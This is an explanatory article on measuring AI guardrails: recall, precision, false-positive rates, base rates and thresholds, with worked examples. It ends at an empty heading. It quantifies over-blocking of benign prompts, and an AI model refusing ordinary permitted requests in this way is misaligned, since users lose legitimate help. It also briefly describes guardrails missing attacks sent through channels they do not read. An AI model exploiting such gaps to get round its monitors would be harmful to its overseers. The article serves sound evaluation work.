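# Reporting the recall, precision and false-positive rate of AI guardrails: quoted figures, measured results and fair comparison

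## What do recall, precision and false-positive rate say about a guardrail?

A guardrail is a classifier that labels the prompts or responses of an AI system, such as a chatbot, as harmful or benign. It is separate from the main model, which writes the answers, and its labels let the application block harmful items or send them to a person for review. Developers usually describe a guardrail's quality with three figures. Recall is the share of harmful items that the guardrail flags, precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign items that the guardrail flags. Each figure is a fraction, so readers need to know its denominator to understand what it means.

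### Where a guardrail sits and what it returns

A guardrail can run before the main model, after it, or both. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, explains in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* that an input guard stops jailbreaks (prompts written to get around the main model's safety training) before the main model uses any computation on them. An output guard catches the harmful answers that innocent-looking requests sometimes produce. Some products use only one of the two.

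A figure measured on one kind of text does not carry over to another. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 18 guardrails on prompts, final responses and the reasoning that some models write before they answer. The average F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was 75.75% on prompts, 70.53% on final responses and 66.31% on reasoning.

Guardrails also differ in what they return. According to the mozilla.ai documentation page *Harm Guard*, HarmGuard returns a score, which is the probability that an item is unsafe, and the software rejects the item if the score reaches 0.5, unless the user sets another threshold. WildGuard, from the research institute Ai2, returns only a yes/no verdict, and its mozilla.ai page, *WildGuard*, leaves the score field empty. OpenAI's moderation service returns both. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised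 Representation* (2025) used the service's yes/no label for precision and recall, and its confidence values for a measure that needs scores.

Meta's Llama Guard gives its verdict as the word "safe" or "unsafe", and *TWGuard* (2026) derived a score from the probability the model assigned to that word. This requires access to the model's internals. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared 19 guardrails, including Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail. Those two expose no scores, so the comparison used only verdicts.

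### The four counts and the formulas

A guardrail's verdict on an item whose true label is known has four possible outcomes. Most work on guardrails, including *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026), treats "harmful" as the positive class. A true positive (TP) is then a harmful item that the guardrail flags, and a false negative (FN) is a harmful item that it lets through. A false positive (FP) is a benign item that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is a benign item that it lets through.

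Take a test set of 10,000 prompts, 500 of them harmful. The guardrail flags 450 of the harmful prompts and 190 of the benign ones.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 450 (TP) | 50 (FN) | 500 |
| Benign | 190 (FP) | 9,310 (TN) | 9,500 |
| Total | 640 | 9,360 | 10,000 |

The basic measures follow from these counts.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
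| Recall (true-positive rate) | TP / (TP + FN) | 450 / 500 = 90% |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 190 / 9,500 = 2.0% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 450 / 640 = 70.3% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.79 |

Recall uses only the harmful row of the first table, and FPR uses only the benign row. Precision uses the flagged column, which includes items from both rows, so it changes with the base rate (the share of all items that are harmful) even when the guardrail stays the same. None of the three can replace another. As *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) notes, high precision does not mean that a system detected most of the risks, and a system with high recall can still have low precision if it also flags many harmless records.

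F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average is. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), here 900 / 1,140. The formula omits true negatives, so the 9,310 benign prompts that the guardrail correctly let through do not affect its F1.

A single F1 score also doesn't show which kind of error a guardrail mainly makes. On final responses, Wu and colleagues measured an F1 of 63.40% for Llama Guard 2 and 62.92% for Llama Guard 4, but found that Llama Guard 2 errs mainly by flagging safe content and Llama Guard 4 mainly by missing unsafe content. That difference would matter to a children's education service or a fiction-writing tool. Kang and colleagues report recall and FPR next to F1 for this reason. Artificial Analysis reports recall with specificity, the share of safe content that a guardrail allows, which is 1 minus FPR (98.0% in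 the example).

Two further measures require scores. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises recall against FPR across all thresholds, and AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, does the same for precision against recall. Both describe how well a guardrail ranks harmful items above benign ones. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) uses AUPRC to measure this ranking and adds F1 to show performance at a fixed threshold of 0.5. An application has to block or allow at some threshold, and *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) warns that a detector with acceptable overall metrics may still block too many legitimate prompts to be usable.

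### Words that hide the denominator

"Accuracy" normally means the share of all items that the guardrail labels correctly, (TP + TN) / total. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) used it as the main outcome in a test of ten guardrails on 1,445 prompts, with the two error rates as secondary measures. *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025) calls the same quantity "defense efficacy rate". In the 10,000-prompt example, accuracy is 97.6%, but a guardrail that never flags anything would reach 95%.

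"Accuracy" can also have a much stricter meaning. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports on two guardrail models that classify text against a policy supplied by the user. Its "multi-policy accuracy" counts an item as correct only if the model labels it correctly under every policy included in the test. The larger model scored 46.3% on this measure and had an F1 of 79.3% on ToxicChat, a public set of real user prompts. The two scores use different data and definitions, so comparing them doesn't show whether the model is good or bad.

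"Block rate" can also mean the share of all traffic that the guardrail blocks. In the example, that is 6.4% (640 of 10,000), which doesn't show how many of the blocks were right. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a guardrail built for production use, states that allow and block rates are not estimates of false-positive or false-negative rates, because those require items with known labels. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) defines a "wrong-block ratio" as benign blocks divided by all blocks, which equals 1 minus precision. In the example, this ratio is 29.7%, nearly fifteen times the FPR, although both figures count the same 190 mistakes.

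Some block rates are measured on the whole application, so they also count the many harmful requests that the main model refuses without the guardrail's help. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) separated the two sources of refusals. The guardrail accounted for none of them when the attack arrived through a channel it did not read, and for 41–45% when it read what the attacker had sent. Its share rose to 99% when the evaluator gave it the plain request behind the attack, which the defence as built could not obtain in deployment. The guarded system's overall refusal rate would not show which of these cases applied.

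"Detection rate" usually means recall, which depends on which attacks are counted. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tested a jailbreak detector at an FPR of 1%. It caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that drew harmful output from the main model and 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts. Both are legitimate detection rates, and the authors do not consider the lower one a defect, since they did not design the detector to find failed attempts. Readers can't interpret either number unless the report says which attacks it counted.

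The miss rate, 1 minus recall, has particularly many names. It is the "missed-attack rate" in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) and the "unsafe-as-safe rate" in *BanglaShield* (2026). These names are self-explanatory, but abbreviations are not. In *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (2025), ASR stands for attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get past the guardrails and the main model together, so lower is better. In *ConceptGuard* (2025), it stands for attack safety rate, the share of unsafe prompts that the main model's own safeguards block, so higher is better.

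F1 scores also need checking, because they may be averaged over classes. *BanglaShield* reports macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores of four classes, rather than the F1 of the harmful class. In the 10,000-prompt example, averaging the F1 scores of the harmful and benign classes would raise the score from 0.79 to 0.89, because benign prompts are plentiful and easy to classify correctly.

### When "safe" is the positive class

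All the formulas above assume that "positive" means harmful, but they work just as well if it means safe. *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception* (2025), which concerns street images, defines a true positive as an image correctly predicted to be safe. Applied to the 10,000 prompts, that convention gives a "recall" of 98.0% (9,310 of 9,500), a "precision" of 99.5% (9,310 of 9,360) and a "false-positive rate" of 10% (50 of 500). Recall and precision now look far better even though the guardrail hasn't changed, and the "false-positive rate" is really its miss rate.

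The same reversal can appear in work closer to guardrails. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* presents Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, which test whether statements follow from a written policy, and claims a near-zero false-positive rate "in identifying logical validity". That wording suggests a false positive is an invalid statement that the service accepts as valid, which a guardrail engineer would call a miss.

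Software can introduce the reversal by accident. The mozilla.ai page *Llama Guard* documents an interface whose "valid" field is true when the guardrail classifies the text as safe. An evaluation script that treats "true" as the positive class will then print figures for the safe class under the usual headings of recall, precision and false-positive rate.

### Test sets with only attacks or only benign prompts

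Many public test sets contain only one class. A set made up entirely of attacks has no benign items, so false positives and true negatives cannot occur, and recall is the only informative figure. A guardrail that flags everything would score 100% recall. Precision is 100% for any guardrail that flags at least one item, which makes F1 misleading. On the 500 harmful prompts of the example alone, F1 would be 0.95 instead of 0.79.

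A test set of only benign prompts can measure only FPR, and a guardrail that never flags anything gets a perfect score on it. *Safety Reconstructed* uses one set, PHTest, only to measure over-blocking and takes its other metrics from other data.

Results tables often have gaps where a test set can measure only one kind of error. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports a false-positive rate of 5.0% and a false-negative rate of 50.0% for Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat. It reports only a false-negative rate for SimpleSafetyTests (1.0%) and for the HarmBench prompts (2.1%), apparently because these sets contain only harmful prompts. Those two low rates don't measure how often the guardrail would disturb an ordinary user.

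A report can validly take recall from one dataset and FPR from another if the guardrail and its threshold are the same in both runs. For example, the public leaderboard of HiveTrace, a guardrail vendor, computes the false-negative rate on a harmful split and the FPR on a safe split. Calculating precision from separate sets like these requires an assumption about the base rate.

### Quoted, measured and locally validated figures

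A correctly defined figure can still be weak evidence, depending on who obtained it and what data they used. Three kinds of figure need to be distinguished.

A quoted figure, or external reference figure, is a number taken from someone else's paper, model card or leaderboard without rerunning the test. The ToxicChat F1 of 79.3%, for example, comes from OpenAI's own testing. A software company that copies it into a table of candidate guardrails without running the model is using a quoted figure.

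A measured result is a number that the reporting party obtained by running the guardrail on named data. For example, Artificial Analysis ran specialist guardrails, a moderation service and some general-purpose models on the same 7,232 prompts from three public datasets. It converted every answer into safe or unsafe and scored the answers against the datasets' labels.

A locally validated result is a measured result on labelled data that represents the setting where the guardrail will be used, at the threshold used there. Suppose the 10,000 prompts in the example were a random sample of what customers typed into a bank's assistant, trained staff had labelled them, and the bank ran the guardrail on them with its production settings. The recall of 90% and the FPR of 2.0% would then be locally validated for that assistant, but not for another bank's.

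Red Hat's *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (2026) shows developers how to test a guardrail on their own machine, using a public dataset of jailbreaks and benign prompts as the example. This gives them a measured result, but "locally" refers only to where the test runs, and the public prompts may not resemble their own traffic.

No agreed rule requires anyone to state which kind of number they are reporting or which definition they used to compute it. Artificial Analysis writes, "Today there is no common standard for evaluating these models". It published that statement in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guardrails in the comparison, but says it carried out the analysis independently. The partnership is a reason for some caution about the ranking of the models, but it matters less for the statement about standards, which the two opposite meanings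 of ASR independently support.

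## Why can a guardrail with few false positives still raise mostly false alarms?

A guardrail with an FPR of 2% flags 2% of benign items, and most applications receive far more benign items than harmful ones. If harmful items are rare enough, these false alarms will outnumber the harmful items the guardrail catches. Its precision is then poor, even though its error rates are the same as on a test set where its precision looked good.

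### Precision at a given base rate

Let R be the recall, F the FPR and p the base rate. Out of N items, pN are harmful, and the guardrail flags pRN of them. The other (1 − p)N items are benign, and it flags (1 − p)FN of those. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms cancels N:

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

The guardrail in the 10,000-prompt example had a recall of 90% and an FPR of 2%. The table shows the results it would produce on a million prompts at different base rates.

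| Base rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 10,000 | 97.8% | 0.94 |
| 5% | 45,000 | 19,000 | 70.3% | 0.79 |
| 1% | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31.3% | 0.46 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 19,980 | 4.3% | 0.08 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 19,998 | 0.4% | 0.01 |

In the lower rows, the number of true alarms falls tenfold at each step, while the number of false alarms hardly changes because almost all the prompts are already benign. False alarms outnumber true alarms whenever p is below F / (R + F), which is 2.2% for this guardrail.

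At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, perfect recall would raise precision only from 4.3% to 4.8%, whereas halving the FPR would raise it to 8.3%. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the developers would have to cut the FPR to about 0.09%.

If the application only blocks flagged prompts, it blocks 2% of ordinary users' prompts at any base rate, so FPR describes their experience better than precision does. Precision matters more when staff review the flags, or when the application warns or suspends users for flagged prompts. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, reviewers would have to read about 23 flagged prompts to find one harmful one.

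### The calculation for prompt-injection detectors

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) applies this reasoning to detectors of prompt injection, which is text meant to override an application's instructions to its model. The benchmark has 40,479 distinct prompts. Shire and Kim used it to test seven detectors: three that they trained on part of the data, two ready-made injection detectors and two general safety classifiers.

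The best of the three detectors Shire and Kim trained, a fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3 language model, had an F1 of 0.988 on 3,918 held-out prompts, 53% of which were injections. They then calculated its precision for traffic with fewer injections. Precision would be 0.893 with 90 benign prompts to every 10 injections, 0.431 at 99 to 1 and 0.070 at 999 to 1. The precision of a second detector, based on the smaller model DistilBERT, would fall from 0.813 to 0.038 over the same range.

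These values are implied, since nobody ran the detectors on traffic with those ratios, but they are consistent with the formula. All three values for the DeBERTa detector correspond to a recall about 75 times its FPR, so with a recall near 99%, the FPR must be about 1.3%. On the held-out prompts, the same two rates give a precision of about 99%.

The ratio of 999 to 1 is less certain. Shire and Kim call it realistic, but they don't derive it from measured traffic. *TWGuard*, which describes a guardrail for Taiwanese users, has some data on harmful prompts in general. The researchers started with 21,012 distinct prompts that people had typed into a Taiwanese assistant. Automatic filters selected 930 of them, and annotators judged 48 of those unsafe. That is 1 in 438 of all the prompts, and the true share may be higher because nobody labelled the ones the filters didn't select.

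The researchers added forum posts and machine-generated variants, which raised the unsafe share of the finished dataset to 7.18%. They describe this share as reflecting real conversations, but it is about thirty times the share they found in the assistant's own prompts. The guardrail in the table would have a precision of 78% if 7.18% of prompts were unsafe, but only 9% if 0.23% were, so anyone deploying a guardrail needs to estimate the unsafe share of their own traffic.

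### The origin of the argument in intrusion detection

Axelsson made the same argument about software that watches computer systems for break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), and expanded on it in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging what an alarm means without considering how rare the event is.

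Axelsson imagined a site with a few dozen workstations that logs a million audit records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, which gives a base rate of 2 in 100,000. With an FPR of 1 in 100,000, 66% of alarms would be genuine if the detector caught every intrusion, and 58% if it caught 70% of them. With an FPR of 1 in 1,000, at most about 2% of alarms would be genuine, even if the detector caught every intrusion. He concluded that the limiting factor is a detector's ability to suppress false alarms, rather than its ability to recognise intrusions.

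He also asked how many false alarms people would tolerate. No experiments on this existed for intrusion detection, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. He took these studies to suggest that most operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. Several detectors in published tests had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than his requirement allowed. He acknowledged that his base rate was a subjective estimate, but the conclusion holds for any base rate that is small compared with the FPR.

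Low precision makes it hard to decide how to respond to alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is expensive, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes policies based on waiting times instead. A guardrail that has to block or allow a prompt immediately is less able to wait, although an application could wait for several flags before suspending an account.

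### F1 also moves with the base rate

F1 includes precision, so it also changes with the base rate. In the table, a single guardrail's F1 falls from 0.94 to 0.01. A ranking of F1 scores from test sets of different composition therefore partly reflects differences between the test sets.

In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 openly available guardrails on 79,331 texts from four public datasets. Three of the datasets contain only unsafe texts, while the fourth, RealToxicityPrompts, contains 35,938 safe and 31,583 unsafe ones. On RealToxicityPrompts, Alibaba's Qwen Guard caught 80.1% of the unsafe texts and had an F1 of 0.69, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard caught 20.2% and had an F1 of 0.31. On HarmBench, one of the all-unsafe sets, gpt-oss-safeguard caught 80.6% of the texts and had an F1 of 0.89. Comparing that F1 with Qwen Guard's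 0.69 on RealToxicityPrompts would make OpenAI's model look better.

On the same benchmark, F1 also changed while the guardrail's verdicts stayed the same. An automatic scorer had rated the toxicity of each text in RealToxicityPrompts, and the researchers counted a text as unsafe if it scored above 0.5. Raising this cut-off to 0.7 reduced the unsafe share of the whole benchmark from 54.7% to 24.4%, and Qwen Guard's F1 fell from 0.756 to 0.494. Some of that fall occurred because relabelling the texts changed which verdicts counted as mistakes. But if recall and FPR had stayed fixed and only the unsafe share had changed, F1 would still have fallen to 0.51.

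Harsh and colleagues justify the 0.5 cut-off by stating that F1 peaks there, but their results show a peak at 0.4 for all five leading models. A peak at 0.5 would be weak support anyway, because more of the test set counts as unsafe at a lower cut-off, which alone tends to raise F1.

A guardrail that flags everything is a useful baseline for F1 scores. Its recall is 100% and its precision equals the base rate, p, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). On this benchmark that is 0.71, which is higher than the F1 of eight of the 14 guardrails. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, it would be 0.002.

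### Which figures carry over to a new base rate

Recall and FPR are each calculated from only one class of prompts, so they stay the same when the base rate changes, as long as the prompts within each class remain similar. AUROC also stays the same under that condition. Precision, F1, accuracy, overall block rate and AUPRC depend on the mix of the two classes, so the reader has to recompute them for a new base rate.

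Reports often give precision (P) and recall but leave out FPR. If they also state the share of harmful items in the test set, rearranging the precision formula recovers it:

F = pR(1 − P) / ((1 − p)P)

For example, *TWGuard* reports a precision of 84.3% and a recall of 56.4% for Llama Guard 3 on a test set that was 20% unsafe. The formula gives an FPR of 2.6%, which matches the paper's figure. If only 1 in 1,000 prompts were unsafe, Llama Guard 3's precision would fall to about 2%. The TWGuard model's precision would fall from 99.2% on the same test set to about 33%. The gap of 15 percentage points between the two models would thus become a sixteenfold difference, although the 33% is very uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm among 532 safe prompts.

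The condition that prompts within each class stay alike is often not met. The DeBERTa detector's FPR of about 1.3% comes from ordinary benign prompts. On 872 harmless prompts about security, system prompts and similar subjects, Shire and Kim measured an FPR of 31% at a threshold of 0.5. If such prompts made up 5% of an application's benign traffic, the detector's precision with 999 benign prompts for every attack would be about 3% instead of 7%. Shire and Kim warn that the 31% can't be used to predict the FPR in deployment without knowing how common this kind of language is there.

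All three inputs to the formula must also use the same unit, so a base rate for conversations can't be combined with an FPR for messages. If a guardrail checks every message with an FPR of 2% and its errors are independent, it would flag at least one message in 33% of harmless 20-message conversations. Errors within a conversation are probably correlated, so the real share would be lower, but still well above 2%.

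### Whether recall or FPR should come first

Researchers disagree about which error should count more. Harsh and colleagues rank 14 guardrails by recall because they consider missing harmful content riskier than flagging safe content. They consider gpt-oss-safeguard's recall of 25% insufficient whatever its precision. In *TWGuard*, researchers at the laboratories of Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom emphasize the false-positive rate. They report that false positives in their deployments made the service worse for users and raised maintenance costs. They add that controlling false positives matters especially where safe inputs greatly outnumber unsafe ones.

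A guardrail that flags every text would come first in a ranking by recall alone, and Qwen Guard, which leads the ranking, flagged about 46% of the safe texts. Neither paper measures the consequences of a miss or a false alarm, and the Taiwanese team gives no figures for those it mentions.

The disagreement is clearest in how they treat Qwen Guard's third verdict, "controversial", which falls between safe and unsafe. Harsh and colleagues count it as unsafe, which raises recall from 46.8% to 84.0% but also raises the false-positive rate (FPR) from about 7% to 46%. The Taiwanese team tested a larger version of the model both ways and found that counting "controversial" as unsafe was less practical because it tripled the FPR.

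A simple cost formula shows what the choice depends on. Let M be the cost of one miss and A the cost of one false alarm. The expected cost of errors per item is

cost = p(1 − R)M + (1 − p)FA

Now suppose that a stricter setting raises recall by ΔR and FPR by ΔF. It lowers the expected cost if

M / A > ((1 − p) / p) × (ΔF / ΔR)

For Qwen Guard on the 14-model benchmark, ΔF / ΔR is about 1.05. With 54.7% of the texts unsafe, the stricter setting is worth using if a miss is at least 0.87 times as bad as a false alarm, and most people would agree that it is. At a base rate of 7.18%, a miss would have to be about 14 times as bad, and at 1 in 1,000 about 1,050 times as bad.

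Recall should therefore come first when harmful items are common in the traffic, or when one miss could do enormous damage. A service that might help someone build a biological weapon could reasonably accept a thousand needless blocks to prevent one miss. That trade is hard to defend for a telecoms company whose guardrail mostly catches insults and sexual remarks, so FPR should come first there. The 14-model benchmark favours recall, but more than half of its texts are unsafe, so false alarms make up a smaller share of all alarms than they would in most applications.

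The formula also shows whether a guardrail is worth running. Without a guardrail, the expected cost is pM, so adding one reduces the cost of errors only if M / A exceeds the number of false alarms per true alarm. The guardrail in the table raises 0.42 false alarms per true alarm at a base rate of 5% and 22 at a base rate of 1 in 1,000.

M should include only the harm that remains after the other defences have acted. If the main model would refuse most of the harmful prompts anyway, a miss by the guardrail does less harm on average. The Taiwanese team applied this principle in its labels. Annotators marked a prompt as unsafe only if the system should block it outright, and left sensitive but less dangerous prompts for the main model to handle. A single value of M is also a simplification, since a missed insult does far less harm than a missed weapons recipe. An application that faces both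 can calculate the expected harm from misses separately for each category, using that category's recall and base rate.

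## At which threshold was a figure measured?

Recall and FPR don't depend on the base rate, but they do depend on the threshold, the score at or above which a guardrail flags an item. Lowering the threshold makes the guardrail flag more items, so recall and FPR both rise or stay the same, and raising it does the reverse. Each guardrail therefore has many possible pairs of recall and FPR, called operating points, and a published pair describes only one of them. An invented guardrail might have these two:

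| Threshold | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 94% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 81% | 1% |

Suppose a rival guardrail has a recall of 88% and an FPR of 2% on the same data. Both figures are lower than the first guardrail's at a threshold of 0.3 and higher than its figures at 0.8, so neither row shows which guardrail is better. To rank them, a reader would need the first guardrail's recall at an FPR of 2%, which lies somewhere between 81% and 94%.

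The two rows do set a minimum for the recall achievable at an FPR of 2%. If the developers applied the lower threshold to a random fifth of prompts and the higher one to the rest, they would get that FPR and a recall of 83.6%. A rival with a recall of 82% at the same FPR would therefore be worse on these data, but the rows don't show whether a rival with a recall of 88% would be better.

The rival's false-positive rate (FPR) often isn't available. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *GATE AI*, collected published figures for competitors of Gate AI, their company's detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks. Among those figures, F1 and recall were the most common and FPR was the rarest.

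### Ways of choosing a threshold

Many evaluations use a threshold of 0.5. If a score s were the true probability that an item is harmful, letting the item through would cost sM on average and flagging it would cost (1 − s)A, where M is again the cost of a miss and A the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is then cheaper when

s > A / (A + M)

If a guardrail's score is the true probability that an input is an attack, the right threshold is 0.5 when a miss and a false positive are equally bad, and 0.1 when a miss is nine times as bad as a false positive. But scores are rarely true probabilities on new traffic. A guardrail trained on data that was half attacks will tend to give scores that are too high where attacks are rare.

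The same threshold also produces very different FPRs in different guardrails. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen prompt-injection detectors on the text that tools such as calendars and bank accounts return to an AI agent. At a threshold of 0.5, their FPRs on harmless outputs from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, ranged from 0% to 78.5%. On a related set from the same benchmark, the detector PIGuard caught nearly three quarters of the injections at this threshold, with an FPR of 20%. When Liu raised the threshold to lower the FPR to 1%, PIGuard caught only 2.1% of them.

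*PromptShield* (2025) reports a smaller drop for Meta's PromptGuard, from 22.8% recall at an FPR of 2.9% to 12.8% recall at an FPR of 1%. Meta's own evaluation found 71% recall at an FPR of 1%, so recall figures at the same FPR can still differ widely if they come from different data.

A figure measured at the default threshold shows what a buyer gets without tuning. It doesn't favour the guardrail, because nobody fitted the threshold to the test items, but it may understate what the guardrail could do after tuning. Shire and Kim searched for the thresholds that gave two ready-made detectors their highest F1 on validation data, and found 0.002 for one and 0.986 for the other.

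The second common method is to choose the threshold that maximises F1, which depends on the mix of harmful and harmless items in the test set. F1 equals twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of the number of flagged items and the number of harmful items. Flagging one more item that has probability s of being harmful adds 2s to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises only if s is greater than half the current F1. If the probabilities are accurate, the best threshold is therefore half the highest possible F1. That is 0.49 on a test set where the highest possible F1 is 0.98, and 0.10 on a set with few harmful items where it is 0.20.

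If developers choose this threshold on the test set, they report the highest F1 the guardrail could have reached on those items. This favours the guardrail, because part of that score may be due to chance. Choosing the threshold on separate labelled data avoids this bias. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), which describes a guardrail for Bangla, used 1,664 texts for training and another 348 to set the threshold at 0.43.

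Shire and Kim also used separate validation data for the detectors they trained. They trained their DeBERTa detector five times with different random seeds, and the chosen thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. F1 on the test set stayed close to 0.988, because it hardly changes across most of that range of thresholds. Goehausen and Sousa saw the same pattern in five training runs of Gate AI, where thresholds ranged from 0.20 to 0.65 and F1 scores stayed within 0.2 percentage points. They describe these thresholds as tightly clustered, but a span of 0.45 is wide. A threshold therefore means little apart from the exact model it was set for, and it may need resetting after a model update.

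A third method sets the threshold from a target FPR. For a target of 1%, developers score a set of benign items and choose a threshold that only the top-scoring 1% reach. Liu set the threshold on the same benign items he used for testing, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors, because a real deployment would have to set it in advance. One of his sets had 585 benign outputs, so the about six highest-scoring ones determined the threshold.

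A threshold keeps the same false-positive rate only on text similar to the text it was set on. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs. A developer who set the threshold using web pages would badly underestimate the false alarms in an agent.

### Gate AI's single threshold

Goehausen and Sousa used a single threshold, chosen under a limit on FPR, for all 12,111 prompts from 16 public datasets. They divided the prompts into five parts and scored each part with a model trained on the other four, which gave out-of-fold predictions. They then chose the threshold with the highest F1 among those with an overall FPR of at most 1%, and applied it to every dataset. For comparison, they also reported the threshold with the highest F1 and no limit on FPR.

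| Rule | Recall | FPR | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 with FPR at most 1% | 95.4% | 1.0% | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Highest F1 without a limit | 98.9% | 4.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |

F1 is higher without the limit on FPR because attacks make up most of the data. The report gives an F1 of 84.4% for flagging everything, which implies that about 73% of the prompts were attacks. With the same recall and FPR but only 5% attacks, F1 would be 89% with the limit and 71% without it. The limit guards against choosing a threshold that suits only a test set made up mostly of attacks.

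Using one threshold also prevents each dataset from having the threshold that suits it best. On BIPIA, a set of injections hidden in emails, tables and other content, Gate AI's F1 was 80.2% at the common threshold and 91.9% when Goehausen and Sousa reset the threshold for that dataset to match a competitor's FPR. They concede that such reset figures are slightly too high, because they used the same prompts to set the threshold and calculate the score. Except in comparisons with one competitor, Lakera, the results table also favours Gate AI by including the reset figure only where it is higher than the original.

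The common threshold may have a milder form of the same problem. According to one passage of the report, it was chosen using the out-of-fold predictions that also supply the headline figures, but according to another, the choice didn't involve the prompts being scored. If the first passage is correct, the figures are probably only slightly inflated, because a single threshold can't adapt much to 12,111 prompts. A bigger reason for caution is that the vendor is reporting on its own product.

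### When a favourable threshold is still informative

A threshold chosen using the test labels can still support a negative result. Shire and Kim tested whether a better threshold would stop their detectors from flagging harmless prompts about security. They first tried the whole range from 0 to 1 for three detectors. No threshold gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and an FPR of at most 10% on the 872 such prompts taken from public collections. Among the thresholds that met the F1 condition, the lowest average FPR was 22.6%, for the DeBERTa detector.

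They then wrote 600 harmless prompts, added them to the set, and used the combined set's labels to pick thresholds, excluding any at which the detector caught fewer than half of the attacks. None of the remaining thresholds brought the DeBERTa detector's FPR down to 5%. The DistilBERT detector could reach that rate, with a recall of 78.9%. Nobody could choose a threshold this way in deployment, so these results are upper limits, and presenting them as the detectors' performance would be misleading.

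Adjusting the threshold helped so little because most scores were close to 0 or 1. In one training run, the DeBERTa detector gave 62.8% of the harmless security prompts a score of 0.1 or less and 32.1% of them a score of 0.9 or more. Moving the threshold between those values can change the verdict on only about 5% of the prompts. Developers would have to change the detector to fix errors like these.

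### Guardrails that answer only "safe" or "unsafe"

Before Llama Guard writes "safe" or "unsafe", it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment (token) that could come next. *Llama Guard* explains that the verdict is always the first token of the answer, so a tester can use its probability as a score. *TWGuard* sets the score to the probability of "unsafe" if the model writes "unsafe", and to 1 minus the probability of "safe" if it writes "safe".

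This assumes that the two words share nearly all the probability. Suppose the model gives "safe" 70%, "unsafe" 20% and other tokens 10%. The formula in *TWGuard* gives a score of 0.30. Liu tested general-purpose models that answered "Yes" or "No", and compared only the probabilities of those two answers. That method would give 0.22 here. The two methods could therefore classify an item near the threshold differently, so a report should state which one it used.

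The method also assumes that the first token is the verdict. Some guardrails, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, write their reasoning first. A tester could still use the probability of the verdict word, but that probability would depend on the reasoning before it and might be close to 0 or 1 even for a borderline prompt.

Kang and colleagues decided against such scores partly because there is no clear evidence that token probabilities are calibrated, meaning they match the real frequency of harm. This is a good reason not to read a score of 0.5 as a 50% risk, but a weaker reason to avoid AUROC and AUPRC, which use only the order of the scores. Their other reason, that some of the guardrails they compared don't provide scores, is stronger.

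A few services return severity levels instead. Microsoft's Azure service returned whole numbers from 0 to 6 when Meta compared it with Llama Guard. Meta's researchers tried each level from 1 to 6 as the threshold and kept the one with the highest average precision on each dataset. This favoured Azure, so it can't have exaggerated Llama Guard's lead. A user of this scale has only six thresholds to choose from and may find that none gives an FPR near 1%.

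### Strict and lenient modes

Some guardrails offer named modes in place of a numerical threshold. *FlexGuard* (2026) scores risk from 0 to 100 and flags items from 20 upwards in strict mode, 40 in moderate mode and 60 in loose mode. The paper also describes setting the threshold on data labelled for the intended strictness, so the definition of harm can change with the mode. Recall in strict mode and in loose mode may then be measured on different sets of harmful items.

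Qwen3Guard's strict mode counts its "controversial" verdict as unsafe, and its loose mode counts it as safe. In *TWGuard*'s test, strict mode had a higher F1 than loose mode, even though its FPR was three times as high. That ranking might not hold on traffic with fewer unsafe prompts. A Qwen3Guard figure reported without the mode could come from either operating point.

A guardrail may also send uncertain cases to a person. *BanglaVeilGuard* describes a policy with three outcomes: refuse, review and allow. The policy's recall and FPR depend on whether prompts sent for review count as flagged.

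### What AUROC and AUPRC hide

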